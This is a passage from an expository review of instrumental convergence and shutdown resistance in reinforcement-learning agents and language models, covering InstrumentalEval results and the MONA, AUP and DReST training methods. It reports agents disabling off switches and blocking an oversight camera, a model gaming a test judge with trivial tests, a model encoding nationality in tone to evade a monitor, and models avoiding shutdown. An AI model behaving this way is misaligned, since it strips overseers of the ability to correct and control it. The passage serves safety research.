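That makes old habits hard to unlearn. Suppose the trained policy uses the exit only once in a hundred trips, and the door then stops giving a reward. If the trainer samples eight trips at a time, about 92 per cent of groups contain no trip through the exit. All eight trips in such a group earn 0, and without a critic there is no stored expectation to compare them with, so the policy doesn't change. With a critic, the stored value of 10 at the door would produce a large negative error on the first failure.

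GRPO also compares whole outcomes, like the evolution strategies that learned to disable the off switch. In the corridor example, suppose four of eight trips take the direct route and the overseer stops two of them, while the other four take the detour. The six completed trips each earn 10 and have an advantage of about 0.58, compared with about −1.73 for each interrupted trip. The advantages add up to 2.3 for the detour and −2.3 for the direct route, so training would favour the detour past the switch. The detour's extra steps would count against it only if the trainer discounted rewards or penalized each step.

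*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that when a program checks the answers, GRPO makes a model more likely to succeed than the reference model it started from. So a model trained with GRPO can store effective means without storing their values, like an actor that runs without its critic.

### Reasoning in words before acting

Even when trained without a critic, many language models are poor subjects for a test of instrumental convergence without search, because they write out their reasoning before they answer. A model can list several options, describe what each would lead to, reject the bad ones and choose. That meets Bush's three conditions for planning, even if the network does no search while producing any one token. Bush and colleagues compare the DRC's route revisions with the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through reinforcement learning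 to correct its reasoning part-way through.

Language models also acquire a lot of information before reinforcement learning begins, from learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing. This includes what happens to a machine after someone switches it off, and how people in stories and essays respond to threats. The term "model-free" describes only the reinforcement learning that follows.

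If a language model tries to avoid shutdown in a test, reinforcement learning may have stored a tendency to do so. The model may instead have worked out while answering that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, or it may be imitating text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train a model on tasks where a particular means was useful, stop it from writing out its reasoning, and then test it on tasks where that means had no use. A stored tendency should persist, as it did in the agents that collected surplus keys. However, the network might still search internally without writing out its reasoning.

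### A language model at different stages of training

The most direct evidence on language models comes from InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The six categories are evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. In one scenario, the model manages a five-day project, a team member falls ill on the first day, and the model has to report to a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. Another language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

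In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson gave these scenarios to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has seven billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally went through reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks. The judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour:

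| Stage of training | Scenarios counted as instrumental | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 13 of 76 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Most of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the final rate was less than half of the rate after supervised fine-tuning. The average score fell less sharply, from 0.303 to 0.224, so part of the drop in the rate comes from responses crossing the 0.5 threshold. Paired tests support a real decrease, with all p-values below 0.05, although the paper's abstract and main text give slightly different values. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family fell from 35.5 to 22.4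 per cent between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training. The researchers did not test its intermediate versions, so it is unclear whether its rate also rose first.

The wording of the scenarios might have affected the scores. Some scenarios describe the behaviour in openly harmful terms, some mention a good cause, and some present people as obstacles. Every version of the model received the same scenarios, so wording could explain the trend only if the model's sensitivity to it changed during training. The three kinds of wording and their combinations explained 15 per cent of the variation in scores on average. The effect of harmful wording had no consistent direction across the versions.

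A further check removed the pattern in the scores that distinguished harmful from neutral wording. At first, a simple classifier could identify the wording from the scores 75 per cent of the time, but after four rounds of removal it did little better than chance. The average score for every version stayed the same to three decimal places. This check may be less informative than it looks, because removing a pattern cannot change the averages if the scores were first centred on them.

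Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem. GPT-4o provided the main scores, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check. The two agreed on 68.75 per cent of responses on average, but on only 55.3 per cent at step 200. Two judges who each marked a random 46 per cent of the responses at that step as instrumental would agree about half the time, so the height of the peak is very uncertain. Agreement rose to 88.2 per cent for the final version, but high agreement is easier to reach there, since two judges who rarely find the behaviour will usually agree that it is absent.

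The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If later versions of the model reasoned for longer, more of their responses would have hit the limit before reaching a decision. This could have lowered their scores even if their decisions would have been the same.

One explanation in the paper is that the training methods keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model cannot explain the fall during reinforcement learning, because the version of GRPO described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, omits it. Other features of the method still limit the size of each update.

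The paper's other explanation is more plausible. A program that checks the answer to a maths or coding problem gives no direct reward for acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. An agent can learn that a key is valuable only if its training includes doors, and this model had little opportunity to learn that avoiding shutdown leads to reward. The fall in the rate is consistent with this explanation, but it provides little evidence about models trained on long tasks where resources and survival do affect success.

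Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, found that adding a short instruction could change a model's rate on InstrumentalEval by tens of percentage points, so a rate measured with one prompt is not a fixed property of the model.

### Whether planning is a condition of danger

Some arguments about dangerous AI apply only to systems that plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds his argument around systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, engage in "agentic planning", and have strategic awareness. He defines agentic planning as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. Strategic awareness means that these models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people and the environment would achieve.

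Carlsmith hypothesizes that suitably intelligent agents of this kind will by default have reasons to gain and keep power. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent the cleanup. An agent that plans could notice an attempt to stop it and look for a way around it.

The Sokoban work shows that training a system with a model-free method does not rule out agentic planning. The DRC meets a modest version of the agentic planning condition, since it makes and carries out plans using a partial model of its world. It has nothing like strategic awareness, because that world contains only boxes, walls and targets. A language model could get much of what it needs for both agentic planning and strategic awareness from human writing and its own written reasoning. Whether a given model uses that knowledge to seek power is a separate question, and Thorstad's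 doubts about inferring catastrophic power-seeking from the usefulness of power still apply.

Some kinds of resistance to oversight do not require planning. Empirical Sarsa learned to disable an off switch using only stored values. Carlsmith allows for this, since he presents his argument as one of several versions of the worry. But the agent resisted only a switch it had encountered in training.

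The opposing view is that behaviour is what counts. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planning procedure almost perfectly. Hoscilowicz takes a similar view of language models. Many accounts of what happens inside a model can fit the same outputs, so he asks instead whether people can elicit, detect and reduce a behaviour. This approach has practical appeal because an overseer whose switch no longer works has the same immediate problem whether the agent planned to disable it or had a stored preference for doing so.

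Whether an agent searches internally matters for safety because testers can only try some situations, and agents that behave alike in those may behave differently elsewhere. Before the interruptions began, for example, tests could not have distinguished Riedl and Harrison's agent, which later ignored the button, from a planner that would have used it.

Knowing the mechanism can also help people predict behaviour they have not yet seen. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the DRC favours whichever of two routes connects first, rather than comparing their lengths. It normally takes the shorter route, but they used this finding to make it take the longer one. They also identified the weights that extend its routes. By making those weights 1.4 times as strong, they got an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

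## Training changes that keep instrumental value from being stored

Ordinary temporal-difference learning stores a value for any means that has led to reward often enough, including means the designers don't want the agent to use. Q-learning limits this only for interruptions, because replacing the agent's actions doesn't affect the values it learns, and a low discount factor limits it only for distant rewards. Three other methods change the training objective. One stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions, another penalizes the agent for changing what it could achieve, and the third removes the advantage of running for longer.

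### Replacing later rewards with approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval" to prevent strategies that earn a high return in a way the designers would not want and that need at least two steps to work. An example is disabling an off switch and then walking to the reward, since neither step would be enough alone.

Training with MONA works as follows:

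1. The agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward.
2. An overseer predicts how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without using what actually happens next, and turns this prediction into a second reward, the *approval*.
3. The training method adds the two rewards and ignores the value of the next state.

For an agent with Q-values, the target changes like this:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
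- MONA: r + approval

This is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding the approval to the reward. Without approval, the agent that can take a key or leave by an exit would store a value of 0 for taking the key and 2 for leaving, so it would always leave. If the overseer knows what the key is for and assigns an approval of 8.1 to taking it, the agent takes the key.

The 8.1 is still instrumental value that the agent looks up when it acts, but it comes from the overseer's prediction instead of the agent's experience of the door. MONA therefore limits the agent to means that the overseer has endorsed.

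In the corridor with the off switch, the overseer might give approval of 8.1 to the first step of the direct route and 0 to the first step of the detour. The detour always ends in a reward of 10, but that reward raises only the value of the last action. The agent therefore stores no value for setting off towards the switch, however often the overseer interrupts the direct route.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher on its training objective by controlling that thing directly. Ordinary training gives an agent a control incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits it to the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval.

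The theorem describes what training rewards, but a trained network could still behave differently. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue a multi-step strategy that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A language model that can already plan when training begins might do so. A short-sighted agent might also set up such a strategy by luck, if the first step earns a high reward in itself.

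### A camera that the agent can block

The clearest test of MONA is Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in only one box, so a camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can nearly double its return by pushing one box in front of the camera and then pushing both into the hole, even though blocking the camera earns no reward in itself.

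The main experiments used value iteration on a table, so the backups came from a known model of the grid instead of the agent's experience. The researchers varied the number of backups, which sets how many steps of later reward can affect a choice. A single backup gives MONA. They took the approval from the values of a policy that pushes in one box and stops.

With one backup, the agent did what the designers wanted, but with many it learned to block the camera. Adding random noise to the approval made the agent less reliable, and it needed more backups to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate number of backups gave good performance without blocking. When blocking the camera took several boxes, the agent needed more backups to learn to do it. In practice, designers would not know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes.

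Further experiments trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. To apply MONA, the researchers split every episode into one-step episodes and added the approval to each reward. The networks again learned the intended behaviour with MONA and learned to block the camera without it.

Another run started from a network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. MONA therefore does more than steer exploration away from blocking the camera, since that alone could not have corrected an agent that already did it.

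Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates for the PPO comparison. The rates come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published result but are not a new replication. Heath also replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to camera-blocking, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

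| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| PPO with MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings once. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or brought the blocking back. One of the classifiers also had to learn from examples of camera-blocking, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer might not recognise the harmful strategy.

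Farquhar and colleagues found similar results with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times and then a program that passed it without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

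In the other task, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The correct decision matched the applicant's finances 70 per cent of the time and the applicant's nationality every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through tone, writing harsher summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model did about as well as possible without information about nationality, and changing the nationality on the application did not affect its score.

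### Foresight that returns through the approver

One objection to MONA is that it only moves the foresight from the learning rule to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove a result that supports this. If the approval for an action equals the average value, under an optimal policy, of the state that follows, an agent that maximises its immediate reward plus this approval will act optimally over the whole task. In the corridor, this agent would disable the switch whenever the stop is a state in the environment, as Q-learning does.

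An actor-critic method comes close to this arrangement, except that its critic learns from outcomes. Using such a critic as the overseer would bring back ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA differs because its approval does not come from a critic trained on outcomes.

The loan task shows how easily outcomes can get back into the approval signal. In one experiment, the researchers gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the rewarded decision, even though the copy was fixed and could not learn to cooperate with it. Nationality then affected the loan decisions again.

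Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to construct approval by how much they depend on outcomes:

- The safest overseer asks whether the action would help a person who intended to finish the task personally. This rules out any plan that the overseer could not carry out.
- A less restrictive overseer judges how useful the action is if the agent continues. The main experiments with language models used this kind, since people can often judge a plan that they could not have produced.
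- An overseer could delegate to a better predictor, such as a prediction market. Traders might then notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object.
- At the far end, the overseer watches the whole episode and calculates the approval from its outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

So the objection holds for an overseer who approves of whatever leads to reward. It has less force against one who judges whether the plan makes sense, because the agent could learn to block the camera only if that overseer saw some merit in doing so. The agent can still learn to make a bad action look good, since it is trained partly on approval. MONA doesn't address this or any other form of cheating that takes a single step.

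### Penalising changes in ability

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is the method from Turner's dissertation that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. It lets rewards flow back as usual but changes the reward. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each of them. The reward for the main task then becomes:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − w × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

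Here Q_i is the Q-function for auxiliary goal i, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and w is a weight the designers set. The numerator sums how much the action changes what the agent could achieve for each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator turns this sum into a proportion. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses.

Suppose somebody offers the agent a master key, which it must accept at once or lose the offer. With the master key the agent can open its door on the next action, so accepting is worth 9. Taking the ordinary key is worth 8.1. Three auxiliary goals, all in other rooms, each have a value of 4 if the agent does nothing or takes the ordinary key. The master key would raise each to 8.

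Accepting therefore changes the auxiliary values by a total of 12. The baseline is also 12, so the penalty is w. If we ignore the small penalties on later steps, accepting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 when w = 2, so the agent takes the ordinary key. When w is below 0.9, it takes the master key.

AUP can discourage instrumental values only if the agent learns them. The auxiliary Q-functions record how useful the master key would be for other goals, and the penalty counts that usefulness against the key's value for the main task. After training, the Q-function used to select actions assigns the master key a lower value than the ordinary key, so the agent leaves the master key alone without having to plan ahead.

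Besides small grid worlds, Turner tested AUP in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. An agent had to complete a task without disturbing other patterns. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, agents completed the task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance. These tests measured unwanted damage, so they are only indirect evidence that AUP would stop an agent from gathering resources or disabling a switch.

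The comparison with doing nothing can also go wrong if the offer of the master key does not lapse. An agent that does nothing for one step can still accept on the next, so each auxiliary goal is now worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 under doing nothing. Accepting raises this only to 8, an increase of 11 per cent. With w = 2, the penalty falls from 2 to about 0.22, so accepting is worth 8.78 and the agent takes the master key.

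An off switch raises the same problem. If the agent could disable the switch now or on the next step, the auxiliary values of doing nothing already include the benefit of disabling it. Designers can reduce this problem by comparing what the agent could achieve after doing nothing for longer, by which time it might no longer be able to disable the switch. But the agent needs a model to predict what would happen during the wait, and a purely model-free learner doesn't have one.

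The weight w is also hard to set. If it is too low, the penalty does not change the agent's choice, and if it is too high, the agent may get the most reward by doing nothing. The right setting depends on how large the task's rewards are relative to the changes in ability that the task requires.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out a further loophole. The penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent built a second agent that worked on the main task and ignored all other instructions, the first agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals might hardly change. The second agent could then gather resources without a penalty.

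### Removing the advantage of running longer

The philosopher Elliott Thornley and his collaborators target one means to an agent's goals, staying switched on. They want to train agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* (courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent would reliably choose a good short trajectory over a bad short one, and a good long trajectory over a bad long one, but would choose at random between a short trajectory and a long one. Thornley argues that, under some further conditions, such an agent would never give anything up to make one length more likely than another. It would then have no reason to resist or seek shutdown.

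Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a reward function called DReST, for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", to train simple agents in grid worlds. The agent repeats the same task many times and cannot tell which repetition it is on. On repetition i, a coin worth c gives this reward:

d^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

- d is a constant between 0 and 1.
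- n is the number of earlier repetitions in which the agent chose the same length.
- k is the number of lengths available.
- m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length.

An agent in a grid might be able to reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and reach a coin worth 4. Under an ordinary reward, backups would give the button a value because the larger coin follows it. DReST divides the coin's value by m, so the best short run and the best long run are both worth 1. A run that misses the best coin for its length still earns less.

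The other factor makes the agent vary its choice. With d = 0.8 and two lengths, the first run has a factor of 1. The second run's factor is 0.89 if it has the same length as the first and 1.12 if it doesn't. Over two runs, an agent that always presses the button earns 1.89, while one that presses it half the time earns 2.01 on average. After three long runs, another long run would earn 0.72, while a short one would earn 1.40. The agent does best by splitting its choices evenly between the two lengths and collecting the most valuable coin it can at each length.

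Learning to reach the coins still depends on carrying reward back to earlier actions, but the longer run no longer has an advantage. An agent that always takes the action with the larger Q-value could not keep to an even split, but one trained by a policy-gradient method can.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) trained neural networks this way with PPO and A2C and tested them on grids that were not used in training. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent divides its choices between lengths, and an even split between two lengths scores 1.

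| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time, so the DReST agents were far from evenly split between lengths. Their higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suggest that random choices kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely. The ordinary agents did better on those grids.

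A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training question offered a good and a bad option for each of two run lengths, short and long. Before training, Qwen gave the long options a probability of 99.5 per cent and Llama gave them 78.9 per cent. After training, on new kinds of task, Qwen gave them 48.7 per cent and Llama 50.2 per cent, and both models almost never chose the bad options.

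This alone does not show that the models would not interfere with a shutdown mechanism, so the researchers also asked questions in which the model could give up some of its score to influence when shutdown happened. Suppose a short run scores 2 and a long run scores 10, and each is equally likely. The model can make the long run 90 per cent likely, but doing so lowers the two scores to 1.8 and 9. Its expected score would rise from 6 to 8.28, so an agent that maximises expected score would make the change. A neutral agent treats the chance of each length as fixed at one half, so it calculates a fall from 6 to 5.4 and does not make the change.

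| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Questions where influencing was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 22.7% | 0.0% |

The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so this is evidence of generalisation. But a model that samples its answers, as language models usually do, would still influence shutdown in an average of 30 per cent of these cases. An agent that faced the choice repeatedly would probably do so eventually.

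Llama may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown rather than to be neutral about run length, and that rule may be more fragile. In some control questions, influencing shutdown would have improved the score for both short and long runs, so a neutral agent should have chosen it. Qwen did, but Llama remained reluctant. The experiments measured the probabilities the models assigned to labelled options and did not observe them carrying out long tasks.

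A comment in the forum discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that the method does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents, the same loophole that Armstrong found in AUP. The comment adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent would not give anything up to delay shutdown by hiding what it was doing.

### What each method gives up

All three methods can make an agent worse at its job, but on different tasks:

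| Method | Value that the agent no longer acts on | Competence lost |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Means that work but that the overseer did not endorse | Good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise |
| AUP | Large gains in ability to pursue other goals | Fast or powerful tools, and tasks that need many resources |
| DReST | Longer running time | Extra reward that only a longer run can bring |

MONA gives up the most performance where the agent could outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer has never heard of the keycard that opens the door from a distance, and gives no approval for taking it. A Q-learning agent that explored would eventually store a value of 9 for taking the card, while a MONA agent could use the card successfully a thousand times and still store 0. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning a famous AlphaGo move that experts at first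 took for a mistake. But they prove that if the approval reflects the values of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

How much attainable utility preservation (AUP) reduces performance depends on whether the task requires the agent to gain new abilities. An agent that has to walk around a vase loses a step or two. An agent that has to build a factory must acquire tools, materials and access, which would also help with other goals, so AUP would penalize steps the task requires.

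DReST can reduce how much an agent collects, but the usefulness measure does not show this because it takes the length of the run as given. In the grid with the button, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while a perfectly useful and neutral agent collects 4 half the time and 2 half the time, an average of 3. Thornley argues that neutral agents would also be useful in the ordinary sense, because they would work towards their goals as if they could not affect when shutdown came. The researchers have not yet tested this. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot would also have no reason to spend time recharging.

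Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that designers should find out how much agents resist shutdown before accepting that loss. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes its own "training tax" as small, but the term refers to how much training the agents need. Both claims could be true, since an agent can learn quickly and still perform worse.

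Thorstad also questions the evidence that the tax is needed. In the largest test he discusses, researchers gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Clearer instructions barely reduce competence, so they are worth trying first. But they depend on the model following instructions, whereas all three training methods are meant to help when it has learned to pursue another goal.
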